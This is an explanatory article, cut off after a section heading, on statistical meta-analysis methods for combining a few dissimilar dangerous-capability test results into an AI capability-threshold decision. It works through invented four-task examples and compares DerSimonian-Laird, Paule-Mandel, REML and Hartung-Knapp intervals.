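# Combining dangerous capability test results when the tasks are few and unlike one another

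## What it means to combine a few unlike tests of a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Typical subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. AI developers and government institutes run these tests on new models. The results inform a decision about whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or an authority has said it wants stronger safeguards.

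A decision about a dangerous capability often rests on a handful of tasks with little in common, such as a laboratory procedure, a hacking exercise and a set of exam questions. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a few clinical trials of one treatment give different answers and they have to judge what the trials show together. The statistical methods for doing this are called meta-analysis. In what follows, each task takes the place of a clinical trial.

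### Thresholds and their tests

Developers mostly write their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. OpenAI puts a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

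Neither description contains a pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' safety policies, found one threshold with a fairly precise number in an earlier Anthropic policy, but that policy didn't explain how Anthropic would measure it. So evaluators have to choose the tasks and then set a bar on each, which is a score they take to represent the threshold. This step is a judgement, and later statistical analysis can't correct it if it is wrong.

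Tasks are few partly because good ones take specialists' time, which is limited. OpenAI has a growing suite of automated tests, but its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also describes expert-led "deep dives" to check that those tests measure the right things. Secrecy also limits the number of tasks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and a detailed public test of pathogen work would itself be hazardous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common thresholds across developers, describes data on biological risk as scarcer than data on cyber risk. Its list of key missing inputs includes experts' estimates of uplift (how much access to an AI model improves people's performance) at each stage of an attack.

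The tests are unlike one another because a threshold describes an outcome that takes several different abilities to reach. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers the design, validation, formulation and dissemination of an agent. A question set about the first stage and a laboratory exercise about the third have different formats and scores, and perhaps different test-takers (the AI model alone in one, people with access to it in the other). Evaluators also want the variety, because ten near-copies of one task would be easier to average but would reveal little more than one would.

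### Four tasks and one bar

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator gives an AI model four tasks and sets a threshold of a 50% success rate on each.

| Task | Success rate | Log-odds relative to the bar | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −2.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 11% | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 25% | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 52% | +0.1 | 0.4 |

The log-odds of a success rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It equals zero at 50%, which is the bar here, so it also measures distance from the bar, with negative values below it. Statisticians like this scale because it has no floor or ceiling, whereas a normal distribution fitted to raw percentages can extend below 0% or above 100%.

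The standard error measures the uncertainty in a task's score due to the limited number of attempts. On task D, a standard error of 0.4 corresponds to about 25 attempts, and the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 34% to 71%. Task A would need some 130 attempts for the same standard error because successes on it are so rare. The standard errors are equal here to keep the arithmetic simple, but they seldom are in real test programmes.

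The four log-odds average −1.5, which converts back to a success rate of about 18%. (Averaging the raw percentages gives 23%, so the scale matters somewhat.) The AI model is well short of the bar on average, but it already meets it on task D.

### The random-effects model

The standard statistical description of such data has two layers. In the notation of Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, it reads:

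yᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here yᵢ is the observed score on task i, θᵢ is the true performance that endless attempts would reveal, and sᵢ is the standard error of yᵢ. The first line describes noise within a task. The second treats the true performances as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ (mu), the pooled mean, and standard deviation τ (tau), the heterogeneity. Together, the lines imply that yᵢ is normal with mean μ and variance sᵢ² + τ².

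In the example, the usual estimators give a τ of about 1.23, three times the noise. A task one τ above the average would have a success rate of about 43%, and a task one τ below it about 6%.

More attempts shrink sᵢ and leave τ where it was. With equal standard errors and k tasks, the variance of the estimated pooled mean is (τ² + s²)/k, which for the four tasks gives a standard error of 0.65. Suppose the evaluator now quadruples the attempts on every task. The standard error falls to 0.62, and unlimited attempts would hardly take it lower. Four more tasks of the same kind, with no extra attempts on any of them, would bring it down to 0.46. (These figures treat τ as known. With four tasks it isn't, which is where much of the later trouble comes from.)

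Psychologists had the same problem with the words and pictures they show to participants. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015) argued in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* that researchers who repeat an experiment need a new, and often larger, sample of these items as well as new participants. The usual calculations of how large an experiment should be ignore random variation among the items, which *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* set out to correct.

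A common summary of heterogeneity is I², the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences between tasks rather than noise. Röver and colleagues define it as τ²/(τ² + s̃²), where s̃ is a typical standard error. In the example, I² is 90%. I² is easy to misread because it rises as the noise falls, even when the tasks differ no more than before. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* by simulating more precise versions of 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. At 4, 16 and 64 times the original precision, I² rose from 18.6% to 29.2%, 84.8% and 96.0%, while the estimate of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no systematic trend. According to *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* (2026), fixed cut-offs, such as calling anything over 50% substantial, have no theoretical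 justification. For a threshold decision, τ is more useful than I² because it is on the same scale as the distance to the bar.

Medical meta-analyses often have about as few studies to combine as the four tasks here. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* (2015) cites surveys of the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews, in which the median number of studies per meta-analysis was 7, 6 or 3. With so few studies, it is hard to say anything definite about heterogeneity.

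That makes it important to know how far to trust an interval. Coverage measures how often, over repeated use, an interval contains the true value. A 95% interval should do so 95% of the time. If its real coverage is 80%, it misses the true value four times as often as its users believe. Röver and colleagues checked coverage by simulation. They fixed the true μ and τ, generated 10,000 artificial meta-analyses for each combination of settings, computed an interval from each one and counted how many contained μ.

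Such a check assumes the two-layer model is correct, and it can't detect an error that shifts every score in the same direction. If evaluators don't elicit an AI model's full ability, all the yᵢ are too low, and neither sᵢ nor τ reflects the error. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Exchangeability and hand-picked tasks

The pooled mean is an average over a population of tasks, but it is not obvious what that population is. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) acknowledges the same problem in medicine, where the classical interpretation assumes that effects come from an imaginary "universe" of similar effects. The paper also warns against treating the studies as a random sample, since researchers design each study in light of earlier ones.

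The Bayesian alternative assumes that the effects are exchangeable, meaning that an analyst expects them to differ but cannot say beforehand which will be larger. Formally, reshuffling their labels in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Exchangeability is a judgement about what the analyst knows, so it requires no sampling, which Higgins and colleagues consider a substantial advantage.

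However, evaluators of AI models usually have some idea of how the tasks differ. For example, they would expect a model to do better on the exam questions than on the laboratory procedure. For such cases, Higgins and colleagues allow a weaker assumption called partial exchangeability, where the effects are exchangeable once the analysis has accounted for known differences such as difficulty. But four tasks provide very little data for estimating the influence of difficulty.

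Task selection is the harder problem, and I² and τ don't help with it. Evaluators pick tasks they can afford and may legally run, and the tasks they leave out for secrecy or danger could be the ones that matter most. The pooled mean is too high for the threat in question if cheap tasks also tend to be easy for AI models, and too low if evaluators deliberately seek out hard steps. There is also no agreed list of tasks to sample from. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

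One option is to stop treating the tasks as a sample from a larger population. In *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018) distinguish three assumptions about the true effects, namely that they are identical, unrelated or exchangeable. Even when the effects are unrelated, a weighted average over the studies at hand is well defined, and its standard error does not involve τ. For the four tasks that standard error is 0.2, which puts the average success rate between about 13% and 25%. The random-effects analysis of the same scores gave the same central estimate but a standard error of 0.65. The narrower interval is correct for these four tasks but does not apply to any others. It would suit an evaluator whose tasks were all the steps of concern, but most thresholds concern a broader real-world ability, and the tasks are only examples of it.

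### What to estimate, and two ways to be wrong

Higgins and colleagues show the limits of an average with two data sets. One contains eight real trials of albumin, a blood protein, in critically ill patients, with no detectable heterogeneity. The other contains 80 artificial studies whose results scatter widely in both directions. A random-effects analysis gives both the same mean and standard error. Higgins and colleagues call presenting only the mean "highly misleading", but *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026) still describes this as the conventional way to report results.

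The target quantity is what a combined result is meant to estimate, and for a capability threshold it has at least four candidates. One is the pooled mean, which is about 18% in the example. Another is performance on a new task from the same population. If μ and τ were known exactly, about one new task in nine would be at or above the bar, but they aren't, so that fraction is uncertain.

When any single ability would be enough for harm, the natural quantity to estimate is the AI model's performance on its best task. OpenAI's Critical level has this form, since either of two abilities qualifies. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of testing that takes the highest level of danger detected by any test as the estimate. In this mathematical model, a test never overstates the danger, so all the errors are misses.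 The probability of failing to detect that an AI model has crossed a danger threshold is exp(−∫r(u)du), where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at danger level u and the integral runs from the threshold up to the AI model's true level. Just after the crossing, that range is short, so a miss is almost certain and detection lags. Real scores, however, can be too high or too low, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the highest true performance, more so as the number of tasks grows.

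When harm requires a whole chain of steps, the quantity to estimate is the chance that the AI model succeeds on every task. If the four tasks were independent steps with one attempt at each, the model would complete the chain about once in 1,400 tries. If a human attacker could do task A without the model's help, the chance of completing the chain would be much higher.

An evaluator can be wrong in two ways. A false rule-out is a conclusion that the AI model is below the threshold when it is not, so the developer doesn't add the stronger safeguards. A false alarm is a conclusion that the model has reached the threshold when it has not, so the developer pays for safeguards it doesn't need or withholds a useful system. The choice of target affects which error is more likely, even before anyone computes an interval. The model in the example is below the threshold when judged by its pooled mean,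 which is a false rule-out if task D alone is enough to do harm. An evaluator who uses the best task instead may find that the model has crossed the threshold, which is a false alarm if an attacker needs all four tasks.

Intervals matter in the same way. An interval that is too narrow leads to false rule-outs more often than its stated confidence level implies, and one that is too wide can leave an evaluator unable to rule out anything. OpenAI, for example, first wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) put the model at that level. Reviewers with extensive access can also remain unsure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was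 low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

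## Estimating the spread between tasks: methods of the 1980s

The width of an interval for the pooled mean depends heavily on τ, which an evaluator has to estimate from the same few scores as the mean. The standard errors give a rough estimate of the run-to-run noise, so the evaluator can estimate τ by measuring the total scatter of the scores and subtracting what noise alone would produce.

By 1986 statisticians had three methods for estimating the spread between tasks that are still in everyday use: the Paule-Mandel estimator, the DerSimonian-Laird estimator and restricted maximum likelihood (REML). *Evidence Synthesis in Probabilistic Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), a paper on combining results about extreme weather, lists the first two among the most prominent. All three give the same estimate for the four-task example, but they can differ widely when some tasks have many more runs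 than others.

### Weighting scores by their precision

Paule and Mandel (1982), in *Consensus Values and Weighting Factors*, wanted to average measurements of one quantity from several laboratories. They worked at the US National Bureau of Standards, where this was a routine problem. Statistical theory says that a weighted average has the smallest variance when each weight is the inverse of that score's variance. Under the random-effects model this gives:

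wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

μ̂ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

standard error of μ̂ = 1/√Σwᵢ

The hat on μ̂ marks an estimate. If τ is zero, the weights reduce to 1/sᵢ² and a precisely measured task can dominate the average. This is the common-effect analysis, which assumes that every task has the same true result. If τ is much larger than the standard errors, the weights are nearly equal, because even a perfectly measured task is only one draw from a varied population.

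An invented example from Paule and Mandel shows the problem with leaving τ out. Method A gives an average of 201.53 with a standard error of 0.15, and method B gives 216.55 with a standard error of 0.25. The averages are 15 units apart, so the standard errors clearly leave out most of the uncertainty. Paule and Mandel estimate a between-method variance of 112.7, and their combined value is 209.04 with a standard error of 7.51.

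The weights can also change the average itself. Paule and Mandel used real measurements of cadmium's heat of vaporization from five laboratories. The plain average of the five laboratory means was 26,598 and the average of all the individual measurements was 26,655, but the weighted average was higher than both, at 26,713. The laboratories with higher values happened to have less noisy averages.

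In the four-task example, the standard errors are equal, so the weights are equal too, and the mean is −1.5 for any value of τ. The common-effect 95% interval is (−1.89, −1.11).

### Cochran's Q and the DerSimonian-Laird estimator

The usual measure of total scatter is Cochran's Q, which takes its name from the statistician William Cochran:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)², with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

Here ȳ is the common-effect mean. Each term is one task's squared distance from that mean, in units of the task's noise. In the example the four distances are −1.4, −0.6, 0.4 and 1.6, and their squares sum to 5.04. Multiplying this sum by the weight of 6.25 gives Q = 31.5.

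If the tasks did not differ, Q would average k − 1, which is 3 here. The average is k − 1 rather than k because the mean is calculated from the same scores, so it lies a little closer to them than μ does. Q is 31.5, and its excess of 28.5 over that average is a sign of real differences between the tasks. Dividing the excess by Q gives I² = 28.5/31.5, or 90%, which agrees with the earlier figure.

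DerSimonian and Laird, in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*, published in 1986, turned this excess into an estimate of τ². When the tasks do differ, the expected value of Q is

E(Q) = (k − 1) + τ²C, where C = Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ

Setting the observed Q equal to its expected value and solving gives

τ̂² = max{0, (Q − (k − 1))/C}

Statisticians call this a moment estimator because it sets an observed quantity equal to its expected value. In the example, C is 25 − 6.25 = 18.75, so τ̂² = 28.5/18.75 = 1.52. When the standard errors are equal, the formula simplifies to the sample variance of the scores minus the noise variance, which here is 1.68 − 0.16 = 1.52.

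The last step is to put τ̂² into the weights and recompute the mean and its standard error. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors then gives the normal interval. For the four tasks it is (−2.77, −0.23), or success rates of about 6% to 44%. Like the common-effect interval, it lies entirely below the 50% bar, but its upper end is much closer to the bar.

DerSimonian and Laird tried the method on eight published medical reviews of 5 to 26 trials each. They recommended it because it needs no repeated calculation and its results were close to those of the likelihood methods. They acknowledged that it treats the sᵢ as known, although analysts estimate them from data. The value k − 1 depends on this assumption. According to *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019), k − 1 adequately approximates the average of Q only when the samples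 within studies are very large. An AI evaluation in which some tasks have only a few runs falls far short of this condition.

### Why estimates stop at zero

Q can fall below k − 1 by chance, which makes Q − (k − 1) negative. A variance can't be negative, so the max{0, …} in the formula sets the estimate to zero in these cases.

This happens often when tasks are few. If every task has the same standard error s, Q behaves like (1 + τ²/s²) times a chi-squared variable with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The probability of a zero estimate is then 61% for four tasks that don't differ at all, and still 32% if the true τ equals s, so that half the variation is real. Bowden, Tierney and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying, displaying and accounting for heterogeneity in the meta-analysis of RCTs*, found Q below its expected value in 6 of 18 real meta-analyses of cancer trials.

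An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that tasks are alike. Röver and colleagues give an example with three studies of a genetic variant in juvenile arthritis. All three estimators gave a τ of zero, but a 95% interval for τ reached 0.33, which would correspond to an I² of 90%.

Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Methods to estimate the between-study variance and its uncertainty in meta-analysis* that the DerSimonian-Laird estimate is correct on average before the cut-off if the sᵢ are known. The cut-off replaces negative values with zero, which can only raise that average, so the reported estimates are somewhat too high overall. But when the estimate in an analysis is zero, the weights return to 1/sᵢ² and the random-effects interval becomes the common-effect one.

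The second effect is more worrying for someone trying to rule out a dangerous capability. Suppose τ and the noise are both 0.4. The true standard error of a four-task mean is then 0.28, but the evaluator would report 0.20 in nearly a third of analyses.

### The Paule-Mandel estimator

DerSimonian and Laird weight the scatter by 1/sᵢ², as if τ were zero, even though they are trying to find out how large τ is. Paule and Mandel instead put τ² into the weights from the start and look for the value that makes the weighted scatter equal k − 1:

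Σ(yᵢ − μ̂)²/(sᵢ² + τ²) = k − 1

The mean μ̂ also depends on τ², so in general there is no direct solution. Their procedure goes as follows:

1. Choose a starting value for τ².
2. Compute the weights wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ²) and the weighted mean μ̂.
3. Compute the excess scatter F = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² − (k − 1).
4. Add F/Σwᵢ²(yᵢ − μ̂)² to τ². If the result is negative, replace it with zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until τ² stops changing.

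In their example with methods A and B, a starting guess of 100 becomes 111.28 after one round and 112.71 after two more. The weighted scatter falls steadily as τ² rises, so there is at most one solution. If the scatter is below k − 1 at τ² = 0, the estimate is zero. The DerSimonian-Laird estimate is zero in exactly the same cases, since the scatter at τ² = 0 is Q.

With equal standard errors the equation needs no repetition. For the four tasks it reads 5.04/(0.16 + τ²) = 3, which again gives 1.52.

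### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates μ and τ² as the values that would make the observed scores most probable. It requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution, usually that true performance varies normally between tasks. *Paule-Mandel estimators for network meta-analysis with random inconsistency effects* points out that the two moment estimators need no such assumption.

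Plain maximum likelihood underestimates τ² because it ignores the fact that the mean comes from the same scores. In the example it divides the sum of squares by 4 instead of 3 and gives 5.04/4 − 0.16 = 1.10. REML corrects this by adding a term for the uncertainty in μ̂. Leaving out a constant, it chooses the τ² that maximises

−½ Σln(sᵢ² + τ²) − ½ Σ(yᵢ − μ̂)²/(sᵢ² + τ²) − ½ ln Σ1/(sᵢ² + τ²)

The first term penalises a large τ² and the second penalises scores that are far from the mean relative to the assumed variance. The third is the correction. Setting the derivative to zero leads to an equation with τ² on both sides:

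τ² = Σwᵢ²((yᵢ − μ̂)² − sᵢ²)/Σwᵢ² + 1/Σwᵢ

A computer puts a guess into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess and repeats this until the value settles, replacing any negative value with zero. For the four tasks it settles at 1.52. Veroniki and colleagues note that the likelihood can be so flat that the search fails to settle, and this is more likely when there are few studies.

### When some tasks have many more runs

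An automated hacking exercise can run hundreds of times overnight, whereas a laboratory procedure might be attempted only a handful of times. Suppose the four scores stay the same, but the standard errors are 0.2 for tasks A and B and 0.8 for tasks C and D. At these success rates, those errors correspond to about 500 attempts at A, 260 at B, eight at C and six at D.

| Method | τ² | Pooled mean | 95% interval |
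|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0 (assumed) | −2.38 | (−2.65, −2.11) |
| DerSimonian-Laird | 0.61 | −1.82 | (−2.72, −0.91) |
| Paule-Mandel | 1.33 | −1.68 | (−2.92, −0.44) |
| REML | 1.29 | −1.68 | (−2.91, −0.46) |

The DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ² is now less than half of either of the other two. Its interval ends at a success rate of about 29%, while the Paule-Mandel interval ends at about 39%.

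The reason is easiest to see by taking the tasks in pairs. For any two tasks, the squared gap between their scores is on average 2τ² + sᵢ² + sⱼ². So each pair gives its own estimate of τ²:

((yᵢ − yⱼ)² − sᵢ² − sⱼ²)/2

Rukhin (2011), in *Maximum Likelihood and Restricted Likelihood Solutions in Multiple-Method Studies*, uses an identity that rewrites the weighted scatter as a sum over pairs. The identity implies that both moment estimators, before the cut-off at zero, are weighted averages of the pair estimates. Each pair has weight aᵢaⱼ, in the notation of Langan, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of heterogeneity variance estimators in simulated random-effects meta-analyses*. For DerSimonian-Laird, aᵢ is 1/sᵢ², and for Paule-Mandel it is 1/(sᵢ² + τ̂²).

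| Pair | τ² from this pair alone | Share in DerSimonian-Laird | Share in Paule-Mandel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.28 | 80% | 23% |
| A and C | 1.28 | 5% | 16% |
| A and D | 4.16 | 5% | 16% |
| B and C | 0.16 | 5% | 16% |
| B and D | 2.08 | 5% | 16% |
| C and D | 0.08 | under 1% | 11% |

Four-fifths of the weight in the DerSimonian-Laird estimate falls on one pair of tasks, A and B, because they have the most runs. Their scores happen to be close together. The Paule-Mandel weights include τ², which makes the tasks count more equally and gives the wide gaps to task D more influence. If an evaluator starts the Paule-Mandel procedure from the DerSimonian-Laird value of 0.61, the weighted scatter is 5.3 instead of the required 3, and successive rounds raise τ² to 1.01, 1.27, 1.32 and 1.33. With two tasks there is only one pair, so the two estimators always agree, as Rukhin notes.

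DerSimonian-Laird can also err in the other direction. Suppose the evaluator had concentrated the runs on tasks A and D, the lowest and highest scores, giving them the standard errors of 0.2. With the same four scores, the DerSimonian-Laird estimate rises to 3.74 and its normal interval becomes (−3.47, 0.48), which includes the threshold. The Paule-Mandel estimate rises only to 1.59, and its interval of (−2.83, −0.14) stays below the threshold. So with DerSimonian-Laird, whether the pooled mean is clearly below the threshold can depend on which tasks were easy to repeat.

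Weighting also changed the estimate in DerSimonian and Laird's own data. For eight trials of the ulcer drug cimetidine, their weighted estimate of τ² was 0.0137, the equal-weight version gave 0.0020, and REML gave 0.0117.

No estimator is best in every case. When the tasks barely differ, 1/sᵢ² is close to the ideal weight and DerSimonian-Laird uses the data efficiently. Veroniki and colleagues review work reporting that DerSimonian-Laird becomes inefficient when studies vary in size and τ² is large. Sets of unlike AI tasks tend to meet both conditions, which favours Paule-Mandel or REML. However, Langan and colleagues found in simulations that Paule-Mandel can overestimate τ² when study sizes differ greatly.

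Medical researchers have been slow to move away from DerSimonian-Laird, which *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* still describes as perhaps the most widely used method. Until 2024, it was the only random-effects option in RevMan, the software for Cochrane's medical reviews, according to Cochrane's *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan*. RevMan now uses REML by default to estimate τ², but Cochrane says its default interval for the mean is still based on the normal distribution.

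### Why the normal interval is too narrow

With few tasks, the normal interval is too narrow under all three estimators, because it treats τ̂ as if it were the true τ. Cornell, Mulrow and colleagues, in *Random-Effects Meta-analysis of Inconsistent Effects*, blame the DerSimonian-Laird estimator for "falsely high precision", but a better estimate of τ² does not fix the interval. DerSimonian and Laird called their standard error "asymptotic", meaning that it becomes accurate as the number of studies grows.

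With equal standard errors it is possible to work out exactly how much this costs. In the standard error of the mean, √((τ² + s²)/k), all three estimators replace τ² + s² with the sample variance of the scores, S² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/(k − 1), unless the cut-off at zero intervenes. The normal interval is then

ȳ ± 1.96 S/√k

and it contains μ whenever the standardized mean

T = (ȳ − μ)/(S/√k)

lies between −1.96 and 1.96. If S were the true standard deviation, T would follow a normal distribution and this would happen 95% of the time. But S is an estimate from k scores, and it varies from one set of tasks to another. When the scores come from a normal distribution, T follows Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. The values beyond ±1.96 are correspondingly more common.

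| Number of tasks (k) | Coverage of the normal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 92% |

The coverage is (2/π) arctan(1.96) for two tasks and 1.96/√(2 + 1.96²) for three, so a reader can check these worst cases with a pocket calculator.

The interval fails when the chosen tasks happen to give similar results, because their scatter then understates how much tasks vary in general. The interval is short even though the mean may be far from μ. With four tasks, S has a 14% chance of being less than half the true standard deviation.

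Half of the intervals that miss the true mean fall below it, which is dangerous because they understate the capability. If the true pooled mean were exactly at the bar, a normal interval from four tasks would lie entirely below the bar about 7% of the time, rather than the nominal 2.5%. With two tasks, the rate would be 15%. The obvious fix is to take the multiplier from the t distribution, and statisticians built on that idea around 2000.

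The percentages in the table apply when the spread between tasks is much larger than the noise. If τ is truly zero, coverage is at least 95%, because the cut-off stops the estimated variance from falling below s². When the standard errors are unequal, the weights depend on the scores, so T no longer follows an exact t distribution and researchers have to find the coverage by simulation.

More runs per task make the coverage slightly worse. Suppose the true τ² is 1.52, as estimated in the example. With a quarter as many runs per task, the noise would be 0.8 and a normal interval from four tasks would contain μ about 88% of the time. With the example's noise of 0.4 the figure is 86%, and with unlimited runs it is 85.5%. When the noise is large, the cut-off sometimes replaces a sample variance that is too small with the larger s², which widens the interval. Extra runs make this happen less often,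 and they leave the number of tasks, and so the uncertainty about τ, unchanged.

In 1982, Paule and Mandel had given similar advice about calibrating instruments. They wrote that when the differences between reference samples outweigh the measurement noise, repeating measurements many times is very inefficient, and a laboratory should use more reference samples instead. They also advised against relying on just two sets of measurements, because two sets give a very uncertain estimate of the spread.

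## Corrections for small samples, 1999 to 2003

Between 1999 and 2003, statisticians proposed several replacements for the normal interval around the pooled mean, which they still estimated with the weighted average. In the four-task example, replacing the interval is enough to reverse the rule-out.

### A larger multiplier

Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Methods to calculate uncertainty in the estimated overall effect size*, count fifteen ways of computing an interval for the pooled mean. One of the simplest, which Follmann and Proschan suggested in 1999, keeps the usual standard error and takes the multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom:

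μ̂ ± tₖ₋₁ × 1/√Σwᵢ

| Number of tasks (k) | Multiplier for a 95% interval | Width relative to the normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.2 |

For the four tasks, 3.18 times the standard error of 0.65 is 2.06, so the interval is (−3.56, 0.56), or success rates of about 3% to 64%. The upper end of the normal interval was 44%. The scores are the same as before, but the evaluator can no longer say that the pooled mean is below the bar. A one-sided 95% upper bound uses a smaller multiplier, 2.35, but at 0.03 it is still slightly above the bar.

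If the spread is as large as estimated, unlimited attempts at the same tasks would lower the upper end of the interval only to about 0.46. Adding two tasks would restore the rule-out if the six together had the same average and scatter as the original four, because the interval would then be (−2.86, −0.14).

With two tasks, the method is close to useless. If the evaluator had only tasks A and B, with success rates of 5% and 11%, the interval would run from under 0.1% to about 93%.

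Follmann and Proschan also proposed a permutation test, which assumes that scores are symmetric around the mean, a weaker assumption than that they are normally distributed. If the true mean were exactly at the bar, each score would be equally likely to fall above or below it. Four tasks have 16 possible patterns of signs, and in the example four of these put the average at least as far from the bar as the real data do, which gives a p-value of 0.25. With four tasks, the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125, and the test needs at least six tasks to reach significance at the 5% level.

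### Rescaling by the observed scatter

A larger multiplier allows for uncertainty about τ, but the standard error is still too small if the estimate of τ is too low. This matters when some tasks have many more runs than others. In the unequal version of the example, tasks A and B have standard errors of 0.2 and tasks C and D have standard errors of 0.8. With the t multiplier, the interval is (−3.29, −0.35) using the DerSimonian-Laird estimator and (−3.70, 0.34) using Paule-Mandel, so only the DerSimonian-Laird interval would support a rule-out.

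Hartung and Knapp in 2001, and Sidik and Jonkman independently in 2002, published an interval that deals with both problems. It uses the t multiplier and also rescales the standard error by a factor that depends on how much the scores scatter:

q = (1/(k − 1)) Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)², with wᵢ = 1/(sᵢ² + τ̂²)

μ̂ ± tₖ₋₁ × √q × 1/√Σwᵢ

Most authors call this the Hartung-Knapp interval, and some call it HKSJ. The factor q is the ratio of the scatter in the scores to the scatter that the assumed variances imply. If those variances are right, q averages exactly 1. Hartung and Knapp (2003) prove this in *An Alternative Test Procedure for Meta-Analysis*. The squared distance (yᵢ − μ̂)² averages 1/wᵢ − 1/Σwⱼ. Multiplying by wᵢ and adding over the k tasks gives k − 1, and the formula for q divides this by k − 1 to give 1.

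With a positive Paule-Mandel estimate, q is 1 by construction, so the Hartung-Knapp interval differs from the normal one only in its multiplier. With the DerSimonian-Laird estimate in the unequal version, q is about 1.77, which raises the standard error from 0.46 to 0.61.

| Interval, unequal version | DerSimonian-Laird | Paule-Mandel |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | (−2.72, −0.91) | (−2.92, −0.44) |
| t multiplier only | (−3.29, −0.35) | (−3.70, 0.34) |
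| Hartung-Knapp | (−3.77, 0.13) | (−3.70, 0.34) |

Using DerSimonian-Laird instead of Paule-Mandel makes the normal interval 27% narrower but the Hartung-Knapp interval only about 3% narrower, and both Hartung-Knapp intervals include the bar. When the evaluator instead concentrates the runs on tasks A and D, only one of the two normal intervals rules out the capability. The Hartung-Knapp intervals are (−3.61, 0.63) and (−3.67, 0.70), so the choice of estimator no longer determines whether the capability is ruled out.

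Hartung had derived the rescaled variance earlier but set it aside. In *An Alternative Method for Meta-Analysis*, the work behind a 1999 journal article, he judged it too sensitive to errors in the estimated weights. He instead used a more complicated estimator, which needed its own cut-off because it could be negative. The simpler rescaled variance is the version that became popular.

### Where the interval is exact

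Hartung proved that, when scores are normally distributed and the weights are correct, the weighted scatter Σwᵢ(yᵢ − μ̂)² follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of μ̂. Under the same conditions, the standardized mean (μ̂ − μ)√Σwᵢ follows a standard normal distribution. Dividing it by √q therefore gives exactly a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the Hartung-Knapp interval contains μ exactly 95% of the time.

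This proof assumes that the evaluator knows the variances, in which case the normal interval is also exact and needs no correction. van Aert and Jackson (2019) gave a better argument in *A new justification of the Hartung-Knapp method for random-effects meta-analysis*. They showed that the Hartung-Knapp interval is the standard one from a weighted regression in which the analyst knows the variances only up to a common multiple. If every assumed variance is half what it should be, the weights all double and the pooled mean stays the same. The usual squared standard error halves and q doubles, so the two errors cancel in the corrected interval.

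When the standard errors all equal s, every score has the same total variance, s² + τ², so a poor estimate of τ can only change all the weights by the same factor. The rescaled standard error reduces to S/√k, where S is the ordinary standard deviation of the k scores. This is true even when the cut-off sets τ̂ to zero, because q is then S²/s² and cancels the s in the usual standard error. The Hartung-Knapp interval is therefore the textbook t interval for the mean of k numbers, and its coverage is exactly 95% for any τ, provided the true performances and the noise are normal.

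With unequal standard errors, an error in τ also distorts the relative weights. In the unequal version, the total variance of task D is 1.9 times that of task A with the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of τ and 1.4 times with the Paule-Mandel estimate. If τ were zero, the ratio would be 16. A single factor can't correct these ratios, so the interval is only approximate.

Hartung and Knapp give another reason to distrust the usual standard error, and this reason applies even if each variance estimate is correct on average. Suppose two tasks both have a true variance of 1, so their weighted mean has a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the evaluator estimates the variances as 0.5 and 1.5, their average is still right, but the formula gives 1/(2 + 0.67), or about 0.38. Such errors make the reported variance too small on average.

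### When q falls below 1

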